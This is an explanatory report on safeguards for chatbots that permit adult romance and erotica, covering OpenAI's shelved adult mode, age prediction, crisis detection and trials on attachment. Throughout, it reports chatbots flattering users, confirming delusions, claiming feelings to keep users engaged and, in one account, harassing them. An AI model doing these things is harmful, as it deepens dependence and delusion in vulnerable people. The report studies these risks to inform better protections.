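# Should chatbots that allow adults romance and erotica have different safeguards against dependence, delusion and crisis?

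## What adult modes permit and which safeguards are in question

An adult mode is a setting that lets a chatbot produce romantic or sexually explicit content it otherwise refuses, and it is open only to users whom the company judges to be adults. It lifts a content restriction, which is a rule about what a chatbot may say or depict. Companies also have relational safeguards, which are rules about how a chatbot may treat its user, such as whether it may make someone feel guilty for leaving. In October 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced an adult mode, which it has still not released. It became a public question that month whether companies that allow romance and erotica should keep their protections against emotional dependence, delusion and suicidal crisis as they are, strengthen them or change their form.

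### OpenAI's plan for ChatGPT

On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults" from around December, on the principle that it should "treat adult users like adults". He said OpenAI had kept the chatbot restrictive out of caution about mental health, and could now relax because it had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" (Axios, *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*, 2025). OpenAI had already revised its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, in February 2025 to permit written erotica in appropriate contexts (Nolan, *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*, 2025).

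OpenAI published the figures behind Altman's claim about mental health thirteen days after his post, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that its updated model broke its guidelines for such conversations 65 to 80% less often than before. It gave no separate figure for romantic or sexual conversations, so Altman's claim applied, at best, to a ChatGPT that did not yet allow erotica.

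Hours before the post, OpenAI had introduced a council of outside researchers and clinicians to advise it on healthy use of its products. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says the company remains responsible for its decisions. In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on the adult mode, and the members objected unanimously. They feared that erotica would foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find a way in, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. One member, pointing to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it meant to go ahead.

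Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* puts the number of advisers at eight. Agreement among eight specialists is some evidence for their warning, but neither Engadget nor The Decoder mentions a study behind it, and the public had not yet used the product. Some OpenAI staff had similar worries, which The Decoder lists as compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content, and the displacement of real social and romantic relationships.

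OpenAI delayed the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it delayed it again to focus on "work that is a higher priority for more users", a spokesperson said, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*. Later that month the Financial Times reported that the plan was on hold indefinitely, and OpenAI confirmed it. The company wanted to return to its core products. It also wanted long-term research on the effects of erotic chats and attachment to AI, and thought there was not yet enough "empirical evidence", according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*.

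Press accounts give further reasons. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sex, and engineers had trouble getting them to write about it reliably. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that models trained on sexual content also produced scenes of bestiality and incest that were hard to filter out. Some investors saw a "relatively small upside" for the risk to the company's reputation. They had just watched the scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which people had used to make fake sexual images of real people, including children. According to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), some employees doubted that the product fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* adds that there was internal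 talk of scrapping the project altogether.

Most of these reasons concern illegal content, minors and money, and have little to do with how a chatbot should treat an adult who is entitled to use it. OpenAI could build a perfect filter and a perfect age check, satisfy its investors, and might still not know whether an adult who flirts with ChatGPT every night needs different protections from one who asks it for recipes. Only the lack of research on attachment bears on that question, which the hold left open.

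In early September 2026, ChatGPT's adult-content option had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotica, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's article *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have announced anything further by early December.

### Explicit text, romantic personas and bids for attachment

In his October post, Altman said ChatGPT would offer erotica and, before that, would "respond in a very human-like way" or "act like a friend" for users who wanted it. These permissions are easy to mistake for a single one, but an adult mode can grant any of them without the others.

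Adult modes may permit three things. The first is explicit text, in which the chatbot describes sex. The second is a romantic persona, a character the chatbot plays, with a name, manner and claimed feelings. Personas usually appear in role-play, where the user and chatbot act out a fiction. The third is relationship-seeking, which is behaviour that invites a bond, such as claiming feelings, describing a personal life or saying it cares about the user.

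Explicit text, a romantic persona and attempts to build attachment can each appear without the others. Suppose a user types, "I can't sleep. Write me a love story." The chatbot might write a sex scene between two strangers on a night train, then offer to change the ending. That reply is explicit, but the chatbot plays no character and doesn't seek the user's affection. Or it might reply as Tomas, a ship's carpenter the user made up last week: "Tomas holds out his hand and asks you to dance." This is a romantic persona, but nobody undresses, and the chatbot drops the part without protest when the user types "goodnight." Or it might write a chaste story about two pensioners in its usual voice, but open with, "I was hoping you'd come back tonight. I get lonely when you don't write." Only this third reply seeks attachment, and a filter for sexual content would not catch it.

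Products combine these permissions differently. OpenAI's adult mode would have allowed erotic text but not erotic images, audio or video, and a spokesperson described the output as smut rather than pornography, Engadget reported. A few months before announcing it, Altman gave a "sexbot avatar" as an example of a product that would raise revenue but betray the company's mission, in an interview that Fortune (2025) quotes. He evidently saw a difference between a chatbot that writes a sex scene and one with a face and a name that plays the lover. xAI had already released the second kind. Grok's companion mode includes Ani, a highly sexualised anime character, as Nolan notes. Such products are companion chatbots, which companies design, or people use, for a continuing friendship or romance.

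The October post also restricted only erotica by age, while the friend-like manner was available to anyone who asked. Altman said ChatGPT would use a human-like style "only if you want it" and would not produce erotica "unless you ask for it", as PinkNews' *ChatGPT erotica is coming, announces OpenAI boss* (2025) reports. A chatbot can be friendly without claiming to have feelings, so the post did not promise relationship-seeking. But the friend-like manner was closer to relationship-seeking than erotica is, and it had fewer checks.

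### What the protections are meant to prevent

Attachment is an emotional bond with the chatbot. One sign is distress at separation. For example, a woman who talks to a companion chatbot every evening may feel low on a day when the service is down. Attachment is not harmful in itself, but it becomes emotional dependence when the user cannot readily control it, or when it displaces sleep, work, care or other people. She is emotionally dependent if she stays up talking to the chatbot until 4 a.m. most nights, has tried to cut down and failed, and no longer answers her sister's calls. OpenAI's guidelines similarly distinguish healthy engagement from exclusive attachment that comes "at the expense of real-world relationships, their well-being, or obligations".

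Delusion reinforcement occurs when a chatbot's replies confirm or elaborate on a user's fixed false belief. If a man writes that his neighbours are broadcasting his thoughts, "You're right to be careful, and they may be using the wiring" reinforces the belief, while "That must be frightening" acknowledges his fear without confirming it. Such replies often come from sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. Sycophancy is a problem in any chatbot, but it is harder to spot in a romantic persona because people expect a lover to take their side.

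Escalation is the movement of a conversation, over many turns, towards stronger dependence, firmer delusion or greater danger. For example, a user may say in the first week that the neighbours "might" be listening, and by the third week the user and chatbot are discussing what "we know" about them. The messages in between may not look alarming individually, so a safeguard that checks one message at a time can miss the escalation.

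A user is in crisis when they show suicidal thoughts, plans to harm someone or loss of contact with reality. A crisis can follow a long escalation or appear in the first message of the day, from someone with no attachment to the chatbot. Preventing dependence and protecting users in a crisis are therefore separate tasks, and a chatbot may do one well and the other badly.

### How the main safeguards work

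Disclosure is the simplest safeguard. The company tells users that they are talking to software, either through a notice in the app or in the chatbot's own reply. It can do this at the start, after a set time, or whenever users ask. Disclosure corrects the mistaken belief that a human is typing, but many users of companion chatbots already know they are talking to software. A disclosure can accompany explicit text without any loss, but it interrupts role-play. If a chatbot playing a ship's carpenter says in the middle of a dance that it is a language model, it breaks the story, so the company has to decide how often that should happen.

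Break reminders suggest a pause once a session passes a set length, and the user can dismiss them. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the text of a New York Times article, traces ChatGPT's version to research that OpenAI did with the lab on heavy users. The study led safety researchers at the company to suggest nudging people to take breaks during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and OpenAI did not act on the suggestion until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. Because the reminders depend only on session length, they require no judgement about what the user is going through, but they also treat a novelist on a deadline the same as a person who has not slept for two days.

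To limit the feelings a chatbot claims, the company trains or instructs the model not to tell users that it loves them, misses them or suffers when they leave. For example, *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the version of ChatGPT OpenAI launched for under-18s in August 2026 uses no romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) argues that the launch proves OpenAI could switch off such behaviour for adults too.

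For adults, limits on claimed feelings are hard to apply to fiction. When Tomas tells the user "I love you", the line belongs to a character the user requested. A company could forbid such lines, allow them only in role-play, or allow them until the user sincerely asks whether the feeling is real, and then require an honest answer. All three rules limit claimed feelings, but they would result in very different products.

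A reality check is a reply in which a chatbot declines to go along with a user's false belief. In OpenAI's published example, a frightened user believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model first acknowledges the fear, then states flatly that "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts", offers a few calming exercises, and suggests talking to a friend, a doctor or a crisis line. The order matters because a bare contradiction may end the conversation. The method depends on the model detecting that the user means what they say, which is harder in role-play. In a ghost story, for example, user and chatbot both say false things by agreement, so the chatbot has to detect when the user has stopped pretending.

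In crisis detection and referral, the model or a separate program checks the conversation for signs of danger. When it finds them, the system may hand the conversation to a model with stricter training, show the number of a crisis line, or steer the user towards someone who can help in person. OpenAI does all of these in ChatGPT.

Crises are hard to detect accurately because they make up a tiny share of conversations. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A test that caught every case and wrongly flagged 1% of healthy people would, among a million people, flag the 100 who are ill and 9,999 who are well, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be right. That many false alarms is tolerable if an alarm only puts a phone number on the screen, but much less so if it breaks off an intimate scene or sends the transcript to a stranger. Dark fiction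 would probably cause more false alarms, since its characters also despair and threaten each other.

In human review, the system passes a flagged conversation to a trained person, who reads it and decides whether to do nothing, contact the user or alert someone else. A person can weigh context that a program misses, but review by a person is slower and less private, and most people would be especially reluctant to let a company's staff read their sexual conversations. Alerts to outsiders are easier to arrange for minors than for adults. Elgan explains that parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive a notice when ChatGPT detects signs of acute distress, though they cannot read the conversation. Few adults would accept the same arrangement with their own parents, so a company would have to find another contact or do without one.

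The three permissions conflict with these safeguards to very different degrees. A chatbot can write explicit scenes and keep every safeguard, though there will be more false alarms. A romantic persona interferes with disclosure and reality checks. Limits on claimed feelings exist to stop chatbots from seeking relationships, so no company can fully allow that behaviour and fully keep those limits.

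### What an age check can and cannot establish

Every adult mode depends on age assurance, meaning any method of establishing or estimating whether a user is an adult, from checking identity documents to predicting age from behaviour. ChatGPT uses prediction, and OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals that include how long the account has existed, what times of day the user is active, usage patterns over time, and the user's stated age. If the model estimates that a user may be under 18, or if there is too little information to estimate age, ChatGPT applies its restrictions for minors, which cover sexual and romantic role-play, among other things. Adults who are wrongly restricted can regain full access by sending a selfie to an outside verification service.

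An age-prediction system can mistake a minor for an adult or an adult for a minor. The Wall Street Journal reported that, at one point in development, OpenAI's system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. Engadget cites an estimate of about 100 million under-18 users a week, so at that error rate about 12 million minors would have passed the check.

The figure describes only one moment in development, and OpenAI responded that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. A user who passed the check would also still have to ask for erotica. Later accounts, from the time of the hold, give only an error rate of around or above 10%, and it is not always clear which kind of error they count.

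On the other hand, ChatGPT has grown from 900 million weekly users in March 2026, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), to 1.2 billion by late September, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If the share of minors and the error rate had stayed the same, the 12 million would have become 16 million. OpenAI could lower the number by treating more doubtful cases as minors. But with about 800 million adults using ChatGPT each week in March, each additional percentage point of adults misclassified as minors would have meant another 8 million people who had to send in selfies or go without adult content.

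Better age prediction can reduce both errors, but a user's age doesn't show whether they are grieving, manic, isolated or thinking of suicide. Even a perfectly accurate age check would admit adults in all of these states. Studies have suggested that 5 to 15% of the population is prone to delusional thinking, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, a summary of the New York Times investigation. If the same share applied to ChatGPT's adult users in March 2026, between 40 and 120 million of them were prone to it. Being prone to such thinking is very different from having a delusion, and most of these people will never be in danger from a chatbot.

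## The arguments for the same, stronger or different protections

A company can give adults who use an adult mode the same protections as everyone else, stronger ones or different ones, or it can decide not to offer the mode. Few people have made a complete case for any of these options, and some of the best arguments come from clinicians writing about companion chatbots in general.

### The same protections for every adult

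Sam Altman is the best-known defender of equal treatment. When people criticised his October 2025 post, he replied that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared erotica in ChatGPT to R-rated films, Fortune reported. In the fuller text quoted by Futurism, he said OpenAI would still treat users in a mental-health crisis "very different from users who are not" and would help people reach their long-term goals "without being paternalistic". Paternalism means overriding a competent person's choice for their own good.

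Altman gave little argument for his conclusion, which needs two premises. One is that competent adults may decide about their own intimate lives, even when others find the choice sad or foolish. The other is that sexual content is a poor sign of danger. A woman who writes an explicit scene with a chatbot on Saturday and goes to work on Monday is in no trouble, while a man who has discussed only physics with it for three weeks and has almost stopped sleeping may be. If the company adds safeguards only for erotica, it burdens the woman without helping the man.

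Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, rejects the comparison with films. In the centre's *ChatGPT Will Soon Allow Adults to Generate Erotica*, she calls it "not really useful" because it plays down the nature and extent of the problems with chatbots. A chatbot also replies to its user, keeps track of what was said and can continue all night, unlike a film, which is the same for every viewer and ends after about two hours.

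The Next Web's *When the machine asks you to stay* (2026) objects that Altman's principle treats consent to use a tool as "the end of the ethical story". A user who agrees to explicit content has not agreed to unwanted advances, for instance, and Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?* describes reports of sexual harassment by a companion chatbot. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), which draws on diaries and interviews with 16 young adults, concludes that the features of companion apps work together to "manufacture intimacy". If a product helped create a user's wish to stay, that wish is weak evidence that staying is good for them.

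Making people want to come back cannot by itself justify a ban, because novelists and friends do this too. Paterson (2025) writes in *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans* that bans based on moral harm alone usually look unduly paternalistic, but that the charge of paternalism is weaker where people lack understanding or choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that supportive relationships can give people the confidence to act on their own wishes, but that companion chatbots may limit independent decisions by encouraging addictive behaviour or dependence.

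On that test, the autonomy argument justifies allowing erotica but not leaving every relational safeguard as it is. A rule that stops chatbots from making users feel guilty for leaving protects the user's choice to leave without overriding anyone's, so someone who takes Altman's principle seriously should want that rule to be strict.

### What therapists and sexologists say in favour

Terry Hanley, a professor of counselling psychology, is wary of both enthusiasm and alarm about AI. In the College of Sex and Relationship Therapists' *AI is the new shiny thing*, Hanley points out that letters, telephones and pornography shaped intimacy long before chatbots. People now use AI to rehearse difficult conversations, explore fantasies or make sense of shame before they see a therapist.

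The psychotherapist Esther Perel recently held a couples session with a young man and his AI girlfriend, Astrid. Raquel Peel, a psychologist who studies relationships, listened to the session and saw "numerous positives" for him. Peel thought he needed to practise basic relationship skills and that Astrid gave him a low-stakes way to do so, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *The rise of AI-human intimacy in therapy*.

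*AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* (Grohol, 2026) extends the case to people who have physical disabilities or social anxiety, have been abused in relationships, or live far from others. A romantic chatbot may let them feel desired, practise setting boundaries and explore parts of their identity that feel too risky to reveal to a person. For some, the realistic alternative is no romance at all, so it would be unfair to compare the chatbot with a good marriage. Disability advocates have long objected to institutions that treat disabled adults as if they had no sexual lives. A rule that required these users to prove they were fit for an adult mode would invite the same objection.

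All of these writers want intimacy to come with safeguards. Hanley notes that AI can offer affirmation and intimacy without the negotiation and vulnerability that clients often most need to learn. The Sexual Health Alliance advises professionals to acknowledge the therapeutic potential while watching for over-reliance and withdrawal from people. When an interviewer asked Perel whether she would advise clients against AI companions, she answered, "You don't start there." She first asks whether they have friends, whether they work and leave the house, and whether they matter to anyone.

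Perel's questions are a better guide to harm than how explicit the conversations are. But the questions reflect clinicians' judgements, not measured outcomes, and a company knows about a user's friends only if the user mentions them. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Sexuality* (Döring, Le and colleagues, 2024) reviewed five years of research on generative AI and sexual health and behaviour, and included only 88 peer-reviewed publications.

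### Stronger protections where attachment is likelier

Even if erotica is harmless, applying the same safeguards to everyone can leave some users at greater risk than others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 1,000 people who use a chatbot for ordinary purposes becomes emotionally dependent on it, compared with five in 1,000 who use it as a romantic partner. A safeguard that prevents half of all cases would leave 0.5 cases per 1,000 in the first group and 2.5 in the second. To reduce the second group's rate to 0.5, the company would need a safeguard that prevents 90% of cases.

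Among named writers, Grohol comes closest to arguing that romance carries more risk. He considers the risks of romantic use "more serious than in companionship use" and perhaps harder to reduce. A chatbot partner that never tires or disagrees may make the ordinary friction of a human relationship seem abnormal. Flattery may also do more damage in a romance because the user trusts the chatbot more. But Grohol does not quantify the difference, and he says that research on romantic use is at an early stage and relies on observation.

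Attachment theory, which the psychiatrist John Bowlby developed to explain children's bonds with their caregivers, gives a reason to expect the difference. According to the theory, people learn from early relationships whether others will be there when needed and whether they themselves deserve care. People with anxious attachment fear rejection and look for reassurance, while those with avoidant attachment are uncomfortable with closeness and keep their distance. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* cites studies in which people with either style were more likely to engage emotionally with generative AI.

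The theory can support either side. Grohol notes that felt security, whatever its source, may help people develop more secure expectations of themselves and others. A man who expects everyone to leave could learn from a steady chatbot that closeness is bearable, and then try it with a person. But Grohol also says that avoidance lasts because it works in the short term. Someone who avoids rejection doesn't learn that he can survive it, and a chatbot partner that cannot reject him gives him less reason to risk it with a person.

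*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* estimates how strongly seeing an AI companion as human-like is linked to problematic dependence through the satisfaction of basic psychological needs. The link was stronger among users with more attachment anxiety, who most needed reassurance. It was 0.13 for those with low anxiety, 0.18 at the average and 0.22 for those with high anxiety. The analysis was exploratory, and the differences are modest. Correlations like these also cannot show whether the distress came before or after the chatbot, as *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* warns about this whole group of studies.

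The best reply to the case for stronger protections is that romance might not make users more attached, and might only attract people who were already lonely. If so, those people would be at risk in ordinary ChatGPT too, and OpenAI should look for signs of dependence everywhere instead of adding safeguards to one mode.

If an adult mode attracted lonelier users, that would still matter in practice, because it would change how often an alarm is correct. If true cases were five times as common in that mode as in OpenAI's screening example, about one alarm in 21 would be correct instead of one in 100. OpenAI could justify acting on weaker signs in that mode, provided role-play did not increase false alarms by as much.

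### When the confidant is also the lover

Grohol describes three roles that people give chatbots (therapist, friend and romantic partner) and says that people move between them in practice. A member of an online community for people with AI partners, quoted in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), reported getting "more help from him than I have ever gotten from therapists". Human therapists are forbidden to have romantic relationships with their clients.

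The American Psychological Association's ethics code prohibits sex with current clients, according to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy. In 2005 the American Counseling Association extended its ban on relationships with former clients from two years to five, partly to give the power difference time to fade, according to Counseling Today.

Psychiatric News' *Pushing the Boundaries of Physician-Patient Relationship* describes a patient who was having an affair with her former psychiatrist. When her new psychiatrist called this unethical, she replied that an adult of sound mind had the right to choose whom to date. The psychiatric profession rejects this argument, which is also Altman's. The former psychiatrist knew her secrets from therapy and could use them to manipulate her, while she knew little about him. Even the possibility of a later romance can undermine the treatment.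 The rule against such relationships therefore applies even if the patient consents and is not harmed.

Some of that reasoning carries over to chatbots. A user may tell a chatbot about abuse, debts and her worst moments while knowing almost nothing about how the company designs its replies. Romance may also distort the help she gets. She might hide suicidal thoughts because she fears the chatbot will drop its romantic role and refer her to a hotline, or believe a flattering answer because it comes from a chatbot she loves.

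Other parts do not apply to chatbots. A chatbot has no sexual desire to gratify at the patient's expense, although Perel notes that it is "programmed as a business product to keep you involved with it". It also has no licence or promise of treatment to breach, unless the company markets it as a source of therapy. Human couples confide in each other every day, and nobody expects them to seek support elsewhere whenever they are sad.

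A complete ban on combining the roles would therefore go too far, but a company could separate them. It could stop a romantic persona from using what the user said in other conversations, and forbid all personas from using what the user confides to keep them talking or sell them a subscription. When the user asks for help with depression, the chatbot could set the romance aside and answer in its ordinary voice.

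### Different protections for an intimate fiction

The argument for a different form of protection is that standard safeguards can misread roleplay or hurt the user. "Let me come to you tonight, where nobody can part us" might be a line for a ghost bride or a plan for suicide, and a filter built for plain speech may miss the suicidal meaning. An intervention can also humiliate the user even when it is correct. If a man describes a desire he has never told anyone and receives a block of standard safety text, he may conclude that the desire was the problem. Someone with anxious attachment might take a break reminder as rejection.

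*Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this position. It reviews 58 sources and proposes safety measures specific to companion chatbots, counting how a system responds to emotion and vulnerability as part of safety. Grohol adds that a chatbot should keep its connection with a user in crisis until the user reaches human help. Neither source is specifically about erotic role-play, but both suggest what a different safeguard could look like. Before the first scene, the user could choose how the chatbot should raise a concern. During the scene, the chatbot could step out of character in a recognisable way, ask one plain question about the user's own safety, and offer to return to the story if the answer is reassuring.

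The objection to different safeguards is that they can easily become weaker ones. A company that doesn't want conversations interrupted has a commercial reason to call interruptions humiliating. Li and colleagues describe their own measures as an agenda for evaluation, not a validated standard, while everyone at least understands the blunt methods. A warning from inside the story could also exploit the attachment it is meant to manage. A character's plea to "stay alive for me" might help that night but leave the user more dependent afterwards. When the danger is clear, the chatbot should drop the fiction, even if that spoils the mood.

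### When the user believes the chatbot's love is real

*De Clérambault's syndrome revisited* (Valadas and Bravo, 2020) defines erotomania as the delusional belief that another person, generally of higher social status, loves the patient. Erotomania is very rare. *Same Gender Erotomania* puts delusional disorder of every kind at about one to three cases per 100,000 people, and erotomania is a small part of that. At the same rate, 800 million adults would include 8,000 to 24,000 cases of delusional disorder.

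In classic erotomania, the supposed lover has had little or no contact with the patient, who imagines signs of love. A chatbot with a romantic persona declares love outright. The nearest precedent is online romance fraud, in which someone also professes love, and *Induced erotomania by online romance fraud* treats the resulting delusion as a new form of the syndrome. *Late-Onset Erotomanic Delusions, Cognitive Impairment, and Ventriculomegaly in an Older Adult* (Ramírez-Rivera and Burgos-Vélez, 2026) describes a 75-year-old man who believed he was in a relationship with a celebrity. He sold his home and sent about $200,000 to people impersonating the celebrity online. His cognition was also declining, so the delusion alone doesn't explain his actions, but the impersonators' replies gave him a way to act on it.

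*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) lists "erotomanic and attachment delusions" among four themes in reported cases involving chatbots. Users with these delusions mistook simulated affection for the love of a sentient being. The cases come mostly from press reports, which, according to the paper, cannot reliably show whether the chatbot helped to start or strengthen the belief, or whether the user was already ill and the chatbot only became the subject of the delusion.

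A standard reality check works badly when a user says a chatbot loves them, because part of what they say is true. The chatbot did write "I love you", but the user is wrong to believe that someone meant it. Paterson discusses the philosopher John Danaher's argument that a machine's show of feeling is no special deception, since we only ever respond to the outward signs of other people's emotions. Paterson replies that humans at least share the experience of having feelings, and most users do not understand how software produces signs of them. Telling users once that the chatbot is a program may not be enough. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA, saw people attribute feelings to it after they had been told this.

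Users also believe in their AI companions to different degrees. Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults with AI partners for *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, and four suggested that their companion might one day transcend the digital world, perhaps to meet them in the afterlife. These statements could be delusions, religious hopes or a lover's way of talking. Flatly contradicting them is appropriate if the user is deluded but insulting if the user is expressing faith or affection, which supports a different form of reality check for romantic personas.

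Removing erotica would not eliminate the risk that users develop the delusion that a chatbot loves them. *Same Gender Erotomania* reports two patients who developed this kind of delusion about their own psychiatrist, so ordinary professional attention was enough to prompt it. For this risk, limiting chatbots' claims to have feelings matters more than limiting explicit text.

### No adult mode yet, or none in a general assistant

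The Next Web's essay makes the fullest case for waiting. It argues that nobody yet knows how intimate chatbots affect people over the years, so regulators should require a mental-health impact assessment before any such feature is widely released, as they would for a drug said to affect mood. According to NDTV, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, also raised mental-health risks and the lack of safety standards when Altman announced the plan. OpenAI put the plan on hold after its advisers objected, which is close to this position.

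A narrower proposal would allow romance in specialised apps but not in general assistants. People who open a companion app are looking for companionship, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some people form relationships with ordinary assistants unintentionally, while using them for work. Users also tell general assistants about medical worries, work problems and family quarrels, so a romantic chatbot there would have more personal information about them than one in a companion app. Some researchers who have studied delusional users' chat logs also recommend keeping romance out of general-purpose chatbots.

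Waiting has risks too, however. *Falling in Love With a Chatbot* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), by the psychiatrist Allen Frances and the writer Noorily, reports that roughly one in five American adults had used a chatbot to simulate a romantic partner by late 2025. It argues that sex is at the centre of an "exploitive chatbot attachment economy". If that is right, a ban in ChatGPT could send users from a company with crisis systems to smaller ones that profit directly from attachment. A delay with no planned test could also continue indefinitely. A limited trial with adult volunteers, a comparison group and a stopping rule fixed in advance would meet the demand for evidence better than an indefinite hold or a launch to hundreds of millions of people.

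### Comparisons with pornography, gambling and alcohol

Legislators usually restrict children's access to pornography but add no protections for adults. The same approach to chatbots that allow romance and erotica would require a good age check and no additional safeguards. The comparison works for explicit text on its own, such as a sex scene between strangers on a train. It fails once the chatbot plays the user's lover, because the chatbot can learn his name and ask him to come back, which a video can't do. A chatbot company, unlike the maker of a video, also receives messages from users who want to die and has to answer them.

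Gambling regulators in several countries require operators to let customers exclude themselves for a fixed period and to look for signs of harm, such as chasing losses. Chatbots with an adult mode could adopt both rules. A user could decide while calm to lock the romantic persona for six months, and the company would refuse to unlock it early, even if she asked. The rest of the assistant would have to keep working, since she may need it for her job.

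Monitoring is harder to copy from gambling, where losses show up in an account, because hours of conversation do not reveal dependence. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* observes that similar amounts of use can mean casual enjoyment or a central place in someone's emotional life. To tell them apart, a company would have to examine people's most private conversations. Exclusion can also hurt in a way that losing access to a roulette wheel does not. Psychiatric Times notes that many users report grief when they lose a chatbot partner to a paywall or a change of features.

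Bartenders in many places may not serve someone who is already drunk. Similarly, a chatbot could suspend romance when a user appears manic, delusional or suicidal, and restore it later. This would restrict users only while they appear to be in crisis, so it fits Altman's promise to treat people in crisis differently much better than his comparison with films does. But drunkenness is usually visible and passes by morning, while mania can last for weeks and a chatbot has only text to go on, some of it fiction. A bartender can also send a customer home in a taxi, whereas a suicidal user may already be at home alone, so the chatbot should stop the romance but keep talking.

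### The facts in dispute

People who disagree about autonomy will go on disagreeing whatever researchers find. Much of the quarrel over safeguards, though, depends on claims that evidence could settle:

- **Romance or sex makes users more attached than ordinary conversation does.** If only relationship-seeking has this effect, companies should restrict that and can leave erotica alone. If explicit text has it too, an adult mode needs stronger protections even without a persona.
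- **Romantic chatbots attract people who were already lonelier, more anxious or more prone to delusion.** This would justify more sensitive detection in an adult mode, even if romance itself caused no harm.
- **Attachment to a chatbot displaces human relationships.** If it more often serves as practice for them, the therapists' case for permission becomes much stronger, especially for disabled and socially anxious users.
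- **Chatbots miss more crises, or confirm more delusions, in romantic role-play than in plain conversation.** Equal treatment depends on this being false.
- **Reminders, reality checks and breaks in character help attached users.** If they shame people or drive them away, the safeguards need another form.
- **Users who cannot have romance in a general assistant go without it.** If they move to less careful products instead, keeping it out of ChatGPT may increase the total harm.

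## Experiments on what makes users attached

Randomised trials can show whether a chatbot makes people attached or merely attracts people who were already lonely. Because researchers assign people to different chatbots at random, the groups are alike on average at the start, and later differences come from the chatbots or from chance. Such trials show that a chatbot that seeks a relationship with its users makes them somewhat more attached within a month, and that talking about personal matters does too. No published trial appears to have isolated the effect of erotica by randomly assigning adults to explicit or non-explicit conversations.

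### How to vary a chatbot's warmth

The most detailed evidence comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They aimed to change how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship without affecting its other abilities. They counted humour and displays of personality as relationship-seeking, as well as claimed feelings, personal disclosures and expressions of care.

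The simplest way to make a model warm or cold is to instruct it to be so, but users can undo such instructions. In simulated conversations where the user asked for a different manner partway through, models given written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale. Models controlled with a steering vector, the researchers' own method, shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

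Each layer of a language model turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers multiply by a chosen number, λ, and add to the activations at one layer. The vector makes the model warm and personal at λ = +1 and cold and formal at −1. At 0 the model behaves as usual, and values in between produce intermediate behaviour.

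To find the vector *v*, Kirk and colleagues generated about 16,000 examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted *v* until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. They used it on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. In a check with 297 people, the replies seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ increased, and they lost little coherence.

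However, the model's average score on standard sycophancy tests also rose, from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. The trials used only values between −1 and +1, but even in that range a warmer chatbot was probably also more flattering. Any effect on users could therefore come from the claimed feelings, the flattery or both.

### The design of the Kirk trials

For the main trial, Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults, representative of the population by age, gender and race, to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A third of them had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year.

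A lottery settled three things for each participant:

- **Relationship-seeking.** The researchers set λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.
- **Topic.** Participants discussed either their own emotional and personal lives or questions of UK policy, choosing from 25 subjects in each case.
- **Memory.** The chatbot either received summaries of the participant's earlier conversations or started afresh each time.

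In a second trial, researchers randomly assigned 1,506 other people from the same pool in the same way, but these participants talked to the chatbot in only one session, then answered questions again after a month without it. Comparing the two trials helps separate the effects of repeated contact from those of a single session. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so comparisons between the trials are weaker evidence than comparisons within each.

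### Warmth and personal topics both increased attachment

As a measure of separation distress, participants rated each week, from 0 to 100, how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Ratings were 6.04 points higher among people whose chatbot sought a relationship (λ above zero) than among those whose chatbot avoided one (λ below zero). The table gives other differences, also on scales from 0 to 100.

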